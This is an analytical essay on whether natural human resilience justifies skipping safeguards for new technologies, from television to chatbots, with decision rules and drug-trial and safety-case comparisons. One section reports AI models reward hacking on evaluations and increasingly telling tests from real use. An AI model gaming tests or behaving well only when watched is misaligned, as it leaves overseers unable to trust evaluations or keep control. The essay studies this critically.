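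None of these figures measures harm. A system that can do a week of programming may be harmless if it can't reach anything important, while a chatbot can encourage a delusion in a single reply. Harm also depends on how many people use a system, what they let it do and which safeguards they have, so it may not have risen in proportion to the 750-fold increase in task length, or at all. But when systems improve this quickly, a careful study may describe ones that people no longer use, and new kinds of harm may appear before researchers have finished measuring the old ones.

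### Whether adaptation can speed up too

In response to the problem of speed, Altman expects people's abilities to rise as quickly as their expectations, and the world to become much richer. The AI that creates new problems could also analyse survey data, look for security holes or help a small regulator read thousands of documents. Companies can also respond quickly when they want to, as OpenAI did when it restored GPT-4o within days of users' complaints.

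AI can help society respond, but it doesn't speed up every part of the response. Suppose an inquiry like Pastore's spends 12 of its 34 months analysing data and writing, and the other 22 choosing members, observing children and reaching agreement. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times faster, the inquiry still takes 1.2 + 22 = 23.2 months. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would increase almost 90-fold at METR's rate. A study of whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier over a year also takes a year to run, even if a computer can analyse the results quickly.

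Slow institutions can also protect people, as Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. A hospital that takes two years to approve an AI system can't suffer from that system's mistakes in the meantime. The outcome depends on whether a dangerous use spreads faster than the response to it. Society may have plenty of time to respond to uses that need a licence, a contract or a new building. It may have less time when a use needs none of these, as when a fraudster downloads a model or a lonely teenager uses one on a phone.

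Extra wealth doesn't guarantee a quick response either. CBS could easily have made research on television violence a priority before 1968, but it didn't. AI may make a safeguard cheaper to design, but somebody still has to decide to use it, perhaps against the wishes of people who profit from the delay.

### Which trait is supposed to keep people in control

People who say that humans will stay in control seldom name the inborn trait that will make this happen. Alertness is a poor candidate because people often miss the errors of machines they are monitoring. Altman says people are "hard-wired" to care about others, which might make them want to stay in charge for each other's sake, but it wouldn't help them recognise when a system was going wrong. Scepticism helps against some falsehoods, but a person who distrusts an AI system still has to work out whether its plan is safe.

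Intelligence is a stronger reason to expect people to stay in control, since it is a large part of why they control other animals and most machines. But AI is the technology most likely to erode that advantage. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, although he thought that level might keep rising. Software already in use beats people at chess and wins many arguments against expert debaters. People can remain in control of a more capable system, much as a company's owners can control an engineer who knows more than they do, but the owners rely on contracts, audits and the power to dismiss her.

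Some inborn tendencies may work against control. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", because people were too impressed by machines to ask what the machines could and could not do. Anderson and Rainie's respondents similarly thought people are naturally inclined to hand over difficult mental work and trust a fluent answer. People therefore need to be able to keep control on ordinary days, when they are tired and the system has been right for months.

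Optimists mention adaptability more often than any other trait, but it can lead people to keep control or to give it up. A town that dislikes its new AI-run planning office might adapt by campaigning to change it. Or its residents might learn which words get an application approved and forget that they used to argue with a planner. Life goes on in both cases, and an observer could call both resilience, but the residents stay in control only in the first.

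### Systems that plan and respond

Most of optimists' historical examples involve technologies that don't react when people adapt to them. A car doesn't try to evade a speed limit, and a loom runs the same way whether or not an inspector is present, so a precaution that works usually goes on working. Wiener saw that learning machines might be different when tricks that used to beat the checkers program stopped working.

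Bacteria are a better comparison in this respect, although they don't plan. Doctors began using penicillin widely in the 1940s, and resistant bacteria soon appeared. People have since kept infections largely under control by developing new drugs and restricting the use of old ones, but resistant infections still directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. People can keep up with a threat that keeps changing, but only through continual work that may never end.

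AI systems already respond to tests in ways that make the systems harder to evaluate. METR has to check its results for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people then review them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish between tests and real use. A model can do either without malice or consciousness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a long record of good test results is weak evidence that people can control it in real use.

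People have long experience of controlling capable agents that have their own plans, such as companies, armies and officials. They use elections, courts, competition and separate sources of information, and some of these methods should also work on AI. But those agents were people or groups of people, who sleep, quarrel, fear prison and sometimes report their colleagues. Copies of the same AI model may share the same faults and work day and night, so methods that rely on people checking each other may need considerable changes.

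Wiener illustrated a further limit on learning from mistakes with the example of a machine that decides when to fire nuclear weapons. Humanity would probably be gone before there had been enough real nuclear wars for the machine to learn from, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything else, including national survival.

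## How the argument changed what was done

In 1954, senators heard that children could handle horror comics but didn't accept the claim. Boeing did act on an assumption about pilots, building it into its safety assessment of the 737 MAX. The table omits comics and compares the other seven cases. Its verdicts cover whether the trait offset the harm without safeguards, not whether the technology did more good than harm.

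| Case | Trait claimed | Who claimed it, and their stake | Decision at issue | What was done | When good evidence arrived | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | Viewers release aggression, or resist what they watch | Feshbach and Singer (researchers) for release; Klapper (CBS employee) for resistance | Whether to limit violent programmes | Voluntary steps by networks, then the V-chip in 1996 | 1970s on aggression; 2007 onwards on voting | Release failed; resistance held in part |
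| Jobs | Workers adapt and wants never run out | Mokyr (historian); Altman (runs an AI company) | Whether displaced workers need more support | A US commission proposed a minimum income in 1966; Congress did not adopt one | 1993 on individual losses; too early for AI | Held in part: jobs came back, but often for other people |
| Automated machines | Alertness and common sense | Boeing (had an aircraft to sell) | How much protection MCAS needed | Approval, then a redesign and new training after two crashes | 1948 on attention; 2012 in Boeing's own simulator | Failed for the 737 MAX; held in part for doctors checking AI |
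| Social media | Children's resilience and ease with technology | Few people outright; Prensky (designer of educational games) came close | Whether to restrict children's access | Little until the lawsuits and Australia's age limit | 2022 on college students; still missing for younger teenagers | Open |
| False information | Vigilance about what others say | Mercier and other researchers (no obvious commercial stake) | Whether AI developers should test for persuasion | OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025; Google DeepMind added manipulation | 2025 and 2026 on chatbots | Held in part: mass campaigns mostly fail, but people seldom notice a chatbot's false claims |
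| AI companions | Caring about people more than machines | Altman (his company makes ChatGPT) | Whether companion chatbots need safeguards | New training for ChatGPT, an age limit and a California law | 2025 for a month of use; nothing yet on years | Held in part: people slightly prefer human replies, but many grow attached to chatbots |
| Advanced AI | Adaptability, or no trait in particular | Altman; Andreessen (AI investor); Thierer (policy analyst) | How much control to require before release | Companies test their models and keep releasing more capable ones | Not yet | Open |

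In five of the seven cases, somebody who made the claim sold the technology or worked for a company that profited from it. That is a good reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't make them wrong. Altman's forecast about jobs is much the same as that of Mokyr, who had no product to defend.

The table can't show how often such claims are right. People argue longest about harms that are hard to measure, so the table leaves out fears that faded quickly, some of which may have faded because people coped.

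### How a claim about human nature alters a decision

People who say that others will cope often shift the burden of proof onto those who expect harm. The clearest case is the 737 MAX. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond in time, so in practice doubters had to show that pilots wouldn't. Zuckerberg argued similarly in 2024 when he told senators that research had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health. If that is a reason to delay action, parents and academics have to supply the proof, although the company holds most of the data.

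Free-speech law explains much of the delay in both media cases. The judge who ruled against the government's pressure for family viewing hours in 1976 relied on the First Amendment, and could have done so without the catharsis theory. Since 1996, American law has also largely protected websites from liability for what their users post, which is one reason the recent lawsuits focus on how companies designed their platforms. The scientific doubt was also real, and Klapper's objections to the early experiments were mostly fair.

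The argument also makes individuals responsible for coping. If a trait protects people, anyone who gets hurt seems to have failed to use it. Parents had to set the V-chip, and they now have to manage the controls on their children's apps. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued an order about what pilots should do, and the corrected software entered service only two years later. Boeing also had a financial reason to believe that pilots needed no simulator training, because it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it.

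The case of displaced workers is weaker evidence that the argument changed policy. President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families in 1969, but it failed in the Senate, where some members thought it too generous and others thought it not generous enough. Cost and views about welfare probably influenced the outcome more than faith in workers' ability to adapt.

Research seems less urgent when everyone expects people to be fine. CBS made television violence a research priority only in 1968, and nobody surveyed the telephone operators while they were losing their jobs. But a company can also neglect research because it fears the results, which is almost the opposite of believing that people will cope, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Meta gave a third reason for ending Project Mercury, saying that its method was flawed. Some questions were also hard to study even with ample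 funding, because few towns still lacked television by the time researchers wanted a comparison group.

People who make this argument tend to treat anyone harmed as an exception. Gaines said comics could not hurt a normal child, and Klapper made an exception for the occasional psychopath. Facebook answered its own slide about body image by pointing out that the girls in question already had body image problems. These descriptions may all be accurate, but it is a mistake to conclude from them that the exceptions need no protection, or that they are few when nobody has counted them. Odgers also singles out teenagers who are already struggling, but her argument is a reason to help them.

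### Why people find it convincing

Many listeners can check the argument against their own lives. They have watched violent films without hitting anyone, and they feel sure they would notice a chatbot trying to manipulate them. This confidence is related to what psychologists call the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves.

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. One of his examples came from the Pacific war, when Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets urging black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. Their white officers withdrew the unit because they believed the message would sway the soldiers, though Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had any effect on them.

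*Understanding the third-person perception*, a meta-analysis of 106 studies, found that people tend to think they are harder to influence than others. The effect appeared whatever procedure the researchers used, and its size varied with how desirable the influence seemed and how vulnerable the other people were. Some people are right to think this, but the members of a group can't all be harder to influence than its average member.

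The third-person effect should by itself make people more worried about a technology, since they think everyone else is easy to influence. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta surveyed 1,361 people in Switzerland about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. Respondents thought deepfakes affected others more than themselves, by 0.77 of a standard deviation. Those who saw a larger effect on others were slightly more likely to want regulation, which fits technology panics better than reassurance.

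The effect could still make people careless about themselves. A man who thinks only other people need protecting may support an age limit for teenagers but never check what a chatbot tells him. But *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (Fu and Li, 2026), an analysis of 726 questionnaires, found that people recognised that AI-generated misinformation could easily influence them too.

A different bias affects whom people think of as tough. In *The thick skin bias in judgments about people in poverty*, Cheek and Shafir (2020) told participants about Jordan, who had grown up either in a family that struggled to pay for food and rent or in a comfortable one. Participants rated how badly Jordan would take 11 unpleasant events, such as an insult from a boss or a broken heating system in midwinter. They consistently thought the poorer Jordan would suffer less.

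One of the 18 studies added a third description of Jordan, which left out the family's finances. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the harm at 6.03 when Jordan was poor, 6.97 when the finances were left out and 7.90 when Jordan was financially comfortable. So they thought both that poverty toughens people and that comfort makes them soft.

Cheek and Shafir also tested two other explanations. One was that participants thought poor people had weaker feelings in general, but they expected the poorer Jordan to enjoy pleasant events more than the richer Jordan would. The other was that participants thought poor people suffer less because they expect bad things to happen, but the gap remained for events that seemed equally unexpected for rich and poor, such as nearly being hit by a speeding car.

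The early studies recruited participants online and probably exaggerated the bias. Cheek and Shafir found a gap of about half a standard deviation in a representative sample of 771 Americans, compared with more than one standard deviation in the first four studies. Teachers and mental-health workers, who are among those who decide who gets help, also showed the bias.

A poor person might care less than a rich person about an overcooked takeaway meal, because they have bigger problems. But a broken heating system is surely worse for a family that can't afford to repair it. Cheek and Shafir cite research in which earlier trauma left people more vulnerable to later trauma, and people under constant stress with little support became less able to cope.

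If officials share this bias, they will underestimate harm in the people whose resilience is most in doubt. Someone with a thick skin bias might assume that hardship had toughened the children Bender was least sure about, those from homes with little support. *People believe sexual harassment and domestic violence are less harmful for women in poverty* reports four studies, with 3,052 participants, in which the bias made people more willing to neglect poorer victims of abuse. All these studies used imaginary victims, and nobody has tested whether the bias influenced any of the decisions in the table.

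### Individual remedies and support for regulation

Relying on natural resilience means expecting individuals to handle a problem that a rule might otherwise deal with. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, argue that attention to individuals can weaken support for changing the system around them. Both are behavioural scientists who now think it was a mistake to spend much of their careers on individual remedies, such as telling households how much electricity their neighbours use.

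Chater and Loewenstein argue that these remedies do little. Two large American government units ran 126 trials covering 23 million people, and the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. They also argue that companies like such remedies. Their paper *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals* begins with a famous 1971 advertisement in which an actor dressed as a Native American paddles a canoe through floating rubbish. Its slogan was that people start pollution and people can stop it. Drinks and packaging companies helped to fund the group behind the advertisement, and they had good reason to prefer a campaign against littering to a law on bottles.

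In 2019, Loewenstein and two colleagues tested the effect on public support by asking 201 Americans whether they would introduce a carbon tax. When the tax was the only option, 70 per cent said yes. When people could also enrol households in green electricity by default, with a right to opt out, only 55 per cent still wanted the tax, even though they could choose both.

To check whether people simply disliked having two policies at once, the researchers offered another group a carbon tax along with a default that enrolled workers in a pension plan. Support for the tax didn't fall. The expert sample, 641 graduates of a public policy school, was hardly more resistant. Their support for a carbon tax or a similar retirement measure was lower when the question about the easy remedy came first, although the fall in the retirement group could have been due to chance. In the last experiment, people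 who learned how little the green default would achieve supported the tax about as much as those who had considered the tax first. False hope therefore seems to explain much of the drop in support.

Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, found a related effect among 1,800 participants. People who read about measures aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to give money to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks wider reform.

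But Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no sign that reading about individual remedies reduced support for government measures among 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students or more than 600 other Australians. They also list earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, people who recalled their own green behaviour became less keen on a carbon tax, but the effect reversed when they thought about how that behaviour reflected their values. Chater and Loewenstein themselves cite a meta-analysis in which green behaviour reduced support for policy only slightly.

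The experiments' results may differ because the participants had different tasks. The Americans were shown an easy remedy while they were deciding on an unpopular tax. The Iranians and Australians rated a list of measures and then answered separate questions about what government should do, so they had less reason to treat the measures as a substitute for government action. The effect is probably real in some settings, but it doesn't occur in all of them.

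A belief in natural resilience might reduce support for regulation more than a green default does, because nobody has to pay for resilience or put it in place. This is a guess, since none of these experiments told participants that people would cope on their own. Researchers could easily test it by having half of a sample read Altman's lines about adaptability before asking everyone which rules they want for AI.

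### The breakdown that did not come

British experts made the opposite mistake before the Second World War, when they predicted that bombing would cause mass psychological breakdown. *Expected Consequences* (Titmuss, 1950), by the official historian of wartime social policy, traces the fear to 1924, when a government committee concluded that air raids would do far more damage to morale than to anything physical. The committee took it as a bad sign that at least 100,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations night after night during the First World War, although sheltering there was a sensible response to bombing.

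In October 1938 eighteen mental-health experts sent the Ministry of Health a report suggesting that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's estimates, that meant 3 to 4 million cases in the first six months of war. Titmuss went through thousands of official papers and found little basis for the fear except "instinctive opinion". But in May 1939, before the war began, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona had told the ministry that acute mental illness had not increased markedly there during the Spanish Civil War.

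Titmuss's *Argument of Strain*, a later chapter of the same history, reports that fewer people attended hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses after the raids on London began in earnest in September 1940. The suicide rate among women in 1941 was about a fifth below its pre-war level. In a study of more than 28,000 clinic patients, psychiatrists connected only about 3 per cent of cases with the raids. Workers whose homes had become permanently uninhabitable missed about six days of work on average, which was not excessive given that they had to find somewhere else to live.

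The bombing tested resilience less severely than the experts had feared. Jones (2016) notes in *Air raids and the crowd* that planners expected 600,000 deaths and 1.2 million wounded in 60 days. In the whole war, 146,777 civilians in Britain were killed or seriously injured. Still, three psychiatric cases for each of these casualties would have made about 440,000, and far fewer appeared in the records.

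The records may have missed a good deal of suffering. Tom Harrisson, a co-founder of the survey organisation Mass-Observation, wrote in 1941 that traumatised people went to bed and avoided their doctors. A doctor near Bristol saw more indigestion after raids, and researchers found that perforated ulcers became more common during the bombing. In 1942 the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis found no significant rise in mental illness, but his report was meant to convince the American government that Britain had not lost its resolve. He warned a year later that the harm might appear only after the war.

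Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, re-examined the medical evidence and found little sign that admissions for mental illness had risen appreciably. They left open whether stress had caused more physical complaints, such as stomach pain without an ulcer. They pointed out that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital, so admissions are an imperfect measure of distress. The experts were wrong to predict mass breakdown, but the extent of less visible harm is unknown.

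Assuming that people were fragile led to bad plans. In 1931 an official committee suggested a police cordon around London to stop people fleeing in panic. Later, the police commissioner asked for 17,000 soldiers, on top of 20,000 reserve constables, to control the crowds. The government was also reluctant to provide deep shelters because it feared that people would develop a "deep shelter mentality" and refuse to come out. Party politics also played a part, because Communists were campaigning for deep shelters. The government gave way when Londoners took over the Underground stations in September 1940.

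Most people did not want to go underground. At the peak, about one Londoner in seven spent the night in a station or public shelter, and by November six in ten were sleeping in their own homes. King's College London notes that the government had not predicted this preference. A survey of several south London boroughs that December found that only about half the people with a shelter close by used it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that if all of them had, deaths and serious injuries from one common size of bomb would have fallen by half. Some of these people died because they were not afraid enough to take shelter, after officials had spent years preparing for excessive fear.

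Evacuation went wrong in a similar way. Planners had worried about a stampede, but the first official evacuation moved only 45 per cent of the expected numbers, according to The Spectator (1950). Many families soon brought their children home. The most common sign of psychological disturbance during the war was bed-wetting, which observers attributed mainly to separating children from their families. The experts had focused on bombs and given very little thought to separation, so they did not anticipate that evacuation would cause this harm.

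Titmuss credits people with "a tough resilience", but he doesn't treat it as simply innate. Rest centres, canteens, compensation payments and casualty services helped people cope with losing their homes. After years of unemployment, many people had useful work, and they could see that richer people were also taking risks. The government cleaned up the shelters and rest centres because the public complained. Jones, Woolven and colleagues give more weight to civilians' own adaptability, and to the large number who took an active part in the war effort. No British city went through heavy bombing without these services, so historians can't say how well people would have managed alone.

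*Public Panic and Morale* argues that excessive precautions can also do harm, by weakening the bonds between people and making them more anxious. The evacuation scheme avoided some of this danger because it stayed voluntary, even when members of Parliament called for compulsion. Fewer and fewer Londoners used it as the raids went on, but Titmuss thought that those who stayed found the bombing easier to bear because they knew they could leave.

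## What evidence should be required

British officials prepared for mass panic on the strength of little more than opinion, and many people who expect others to cope with a new technology have no better evidence. Either forecast may turn out to be right. But before a government or a company relies on an inborn trait instead of a safeguard, whoever says the trait is enough should pass seven tests:

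1. Name the trait and explain how it reduces the harm. Thierer's "remarkable coping capabilities" would not pass.
2. Measure the trait's strength against the actual technology. Boeing left the competing alarms out of its simulator test.
3. Report results for the vulnerable minority as well as the average. The Surgeon General's committee could not say how many children were vulnerable to violent television.
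4. Compare the trait's speed with the speed of the harm. Displaced workers in Pennsylvania found new jobs, but they were still earning much less five years later.
5. Check that the technology doesn't weaken the trait or learn to get round it. Samuel's checkers program stopped falling for tricks that had once beaten it.
6. Have people without a stake do the testing, and give them access to the data. Meta ended Project Mercury and did not publish the results.
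7. Fix a prediction in advance, with an action that follows if it fails. Simon and colleagues made a clear forecast about AI misinformation in 2023, but nobody had agreed what to do if chatbots later proved persuasive.

Few claims will pass all seven perfectly. How sure people need to be depends on what they stand to lose, and a small risk doesn't justify years of research.

### A decision rule

Suppose a government must either require a safeguard or rely on people's natural resilience. Let q be the probability that resilience is enough, and L the loss if it is not. Let r be the share of that loss the safeguard would prevent, and C the safeguard's cost, including any benefits people miss because of it.

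If the government relies on the trait alone, the expected loss is (1 − q)L. If it adds the safeguard, it pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of (1 − q)(1 − r)L. Relying on the trait alone is better when

(1 − q)L < C + (1 − q)(1 − r)L.

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves (1 − q)rL < C, and rearranging gives

q > 1 − C/(rL).

A safeguard that costs 1 and would halve a loss of 100 is worth having unless q, the probability that people will cope, exceeds 1 − 1/(0.5 × 100) = 0.98. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that people will cope should still want the safeguard, because the expected loss is 5 without it and 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 with it. At 99 per cent, the figures are 1 and 1.5, so the safeguard is no longer worth having.

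The required confidence rises with the size of the possible loss, if C and r stay the same:

| Loss if the trait fails (L) | Confidence needed to rely on the trait alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | None, since the safeguard costs as much as it could save |
| 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.98% |

Two people can therefore agree that children will probably be fine and still disagree about a safeguard, because they have different losses in mind. Under the rule, people who want a safeguard also need evidence that it works. If a measure would prevent only 2 per cent of a loss of 100, the required confidence falls to 50 per cent. A reminder that a chatbot is a machine might be such a measure.

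A company and its customers can reach different answers from the same evidence. If the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, its own L is 10, and it needs to be only 80 per cent sure. Other people would bear the remaining 90, and for them 80 per cent is far too low. Lawsuits and fines narrow this difference by making the company pay for more of the harm, but they often come years later.

The rule is a simplification. A trait may prevent only part of a harm, in which case L should be the loss that remains. A safeguard may also make people less careful, which lowers r. And because q is a judgement, an optimist can always pick a convenient number. The tests guard against this by requiring evidence that would change a reasonable person's estimate of q.

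### Harm that nobody can undo

Under the rule, people decide only once. Often they can wait and learn more first, which is most useful when the harm would be permanent.

Suppose a new product is worth 20 to society if people cope with it and causes a permanent loss of 100 if they don't, and there is a 90 per cent chance that they will cope. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, which is better than never releasing it. If a year's trial would settle whether people can cope, and the trial and the delay would together reduce the expected value by 3, then running the trial first has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15, because the company would release the product only if people could cope with it.

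If the company could instead withdraw the product as soon as trouble appeared, limiting the loss to 5, releasing it immediately would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5, more than waiting for the trial. Wildavsky's preference for learning from mistakes makes sense here but is dangerous in the first case.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of developing a wilderness to argue that a decision people can't reverse has an extra drawback, because they lose the chance to act on what they learn later. This applies even if they don't mind taking risks.

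Waiting can itself cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while regulators study a useful drug. It is also pointless if nobody uses the time to gather evidence, and Wildavsky was right that some dangers become visible only when people start using a technology. A company can often get much of the benefit of both waiting and launching by releasing the product to a limited group first, provided it keeps a comparison group and is willing to stop the release.

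### What a clean result can show

People who think a technology is safe often say that nobody has been hurt in the trials. This evidence is stronger when the trials include more people. Statisticians use the rule of three, which says that if none of n people suffer a harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n.

A study that finds no harm among 3,000 people is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, each person has a 0.999 chance of escaping harm, so the chance that all 3,000 escape is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. Researchers conventionally don't rule out a rate that would give their result at least 5 per cent of the time. In a product with 800 million users, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 800,000 people harmed.

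The limit is much higher for a vulnerable minority. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule applies to subgroups too. If only 60 of the 3,000 participants were recently bereaved, and none came to harm, the rate among bereaved people could still be as high as 3 in 60, or 5 per cent.

These figures also depend on researchers having noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they studied and for how long. A questionnaire about mood, for example, could easily miss a delusion, and a month-long study can't detect harm that takes a year to appear.

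Many of the harms people fear from AI also happen without it, so a study will rarely find none at all. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes how researchers handled this problem when studying whether an inhaled painkiller damaged the liver. They planned to follow 1,250 patients who received the drug. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a group, so they also followed a similar number of patients who had not received the drug. A study of chatbots and psychosis would need a comparison group for the same reason.

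### "We have always adapted"

Humanity's survival so far, which optimists sometimes cite, doesn't show that disasters capable of killing everyone are unlikely. If one had happened, nobody would be left to examine the historical record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on past frequencies therefore systematically understate the danger of catastrophes that destroy observers.

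Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He considers a supervolcano that has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each period, with life having a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors would typically find eruptions in only about 1 period in 11, because life seldom survives many eruptions. The true rate would be 5.5 times the one they saw.

Thomas replies that survival is itself evidence. Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find 2 eruptions. If the true chance were 50 per cent, life would have had about a 1 in 500,000 chance of lasting that long. If it were 1 in 11, the chance would have been about 15 per cent. The survivors therefore have strong reason to believe the lower figure. Thomas shows that this cancels the bias, so the frequency they observed is a fair estimate.

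His argument seems right, but it gives little reason to feel safe about new technology. *Homo sapiens* has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for about 200,000 years, which is good evidence that they rarely cause extinctions. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons only since 1949. If every year is equally dangerous, then by the rule of three, 77 years without a nuclear war between them are compatible with a risk of nearly 4 per cent a year. We have hardly any record for AI systems that can outwit the people in charge of them.

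Another of Thomas's examples better fits everyday uses of history. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet, because he could only have picked people who were still alive. If he had chosen ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, he would have learned a lot.

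Lists of technologies that people got used to usually resemble the first group, because the people who compile them belong to societies that survived. To test the claim, a historian would have to choose the technologies and societies before looking up what happened to each. The list would then include peoples conquered with the help of firearms and steamships. Many of their descendants adapted too, but few people would call the outcome a success.

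### Drug approval

Drug regulators have long experience of separating a drug's effects from natural recovery. A patient who takes a new pill and recovers might have recovered anyway, so American law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" before a company can sell a drug. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains that companies must distinguish the drug's effect from other influences, including spontaneous changes in the disease. They usually do so with a control group, and the patients in it who take a placebo show how much people recover without the drug.

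A trial of a new technology could measure natural resilience in a similar way. One group would go without the technology, a second would use it, and a third would use it with a safeguard. The difference between the first two groups is the harm that remains after people have coped as well as they can. Comparing the second and third groups shows how much of that harm the safeguard prevents, which is r in the decision rule.

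The FDA also considers whether researchers planned their analysis in advance, since they might otherwise pick whichever outcome looked best. It approves an effective drug only if the benefits outweigh the risks, and it may require stronger evidence of benefit when the risks are greater.

Drug trials are not very good at finding rare harms. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) covers drugs that people will take for months or years to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening. Regulators normally expect companies to give such a drug to about 1,500 people in all, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 people has a serious reaction, the yearly rate could still be 3 per cent. Under the guideline, regulators do not expect the trials to characterise reactions that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

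Regulators want larger studies when a drug's benefit is small, when only a fraction of the healthy people who take it will benefit, or when it might add to a problem that is already common. A companion chatbot for teenagers could well meet all three conditions. The four-week ChatGPT trial was a respectable size for a short study, but nobody has followed 300 people for six months in a comparable trial.

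Drug approval doesn't fully meet the demand for independent testers, because companies run most of the trials. The FDA compensates by examining the trial data. Chatbots also change more often than pills, so a year-long trial may outlast the version it began with. Regulators could test features that persist across versions, such as memory or an expressive voice, and require a new trial only after a major change.

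The standard for drugs is a compromise between caution and delay. In February 2026, FDA officials announced that one good trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former officials were concerned about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their frameworks for advanced AI.

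*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For software that reads medical scans, the objective might be to miss no more cancers than two doctors working without it. The argument might be that a doctor will catch the software's mistakes, and the evidence would be a trial in which researchers planted errors. The scope might be trained radiologists who read up to 50 scans a day. Once a hospital has written this down, critics can examine the assumption that doctors will stay alert. If managers later want radiologists to read 100 scans a day, they know that the evidence doesn't cover that workload.

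A bad safety case can be worse than none. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes this finding. The assumption applied the historical argument for resilience to a machine, and it discouraged people from looking for a fault that was already there.

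Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes what went wrong with the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. The manufacturers wrote it without involving anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft. Officials accepted it during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, still lacked a proper remedy. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, but Haddon-Cave's criticism of the old approach is still valid.

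Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the name without enough of the method. In their view, developers concentrate on release and argue that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they rely mainly on careful decisions throughout the design. Developers have a strong reason to overrate users' good sense if they turn to it only at the end, when changing the system has become expensive.

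### How the claims about AI do on the tests

The table applies the seven tests to five claims about AI. "Mixed" means the evidence is partial or conflicting, and "untested" means nobody has good evidence either way.

| Test | Workers will find new jobs | Overseers will catch errors | People are hard to fool | People prefer human company | People will stay in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named trait and mechanism | Passed | Passed | Passed | Mixed | Failed |
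| Strength against AI itself | Mixed | Mixed | Failed | Mixed | Untested |
| Vulnerable minority | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Speed | Untested | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
| AI doesn't weaken or evade the trait | Untested | Mixed | Failed | Untested | Untested |
| Independent testers with data | Passed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Prediction and response fixed in advance | Failed | Failed | Mixed | Failed | Failed |

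The claim about jobs does best, partly because statistical agencies and university researchers can use payroll records that AI companies don't control. These records have not yet shown where the missing young workers went. Sweden has data on its whole workforce, so researchers there could follow everyone who trained for an occupation exposed to AI and compare their pay, whatever job they ended up in, with that of similar people who trained for other work. The government could promise to extend retraining and income support if the pay gap after two years was more than, say, 10 per cent, so that it wouldn't have to start debating support after people had already lost their savings.

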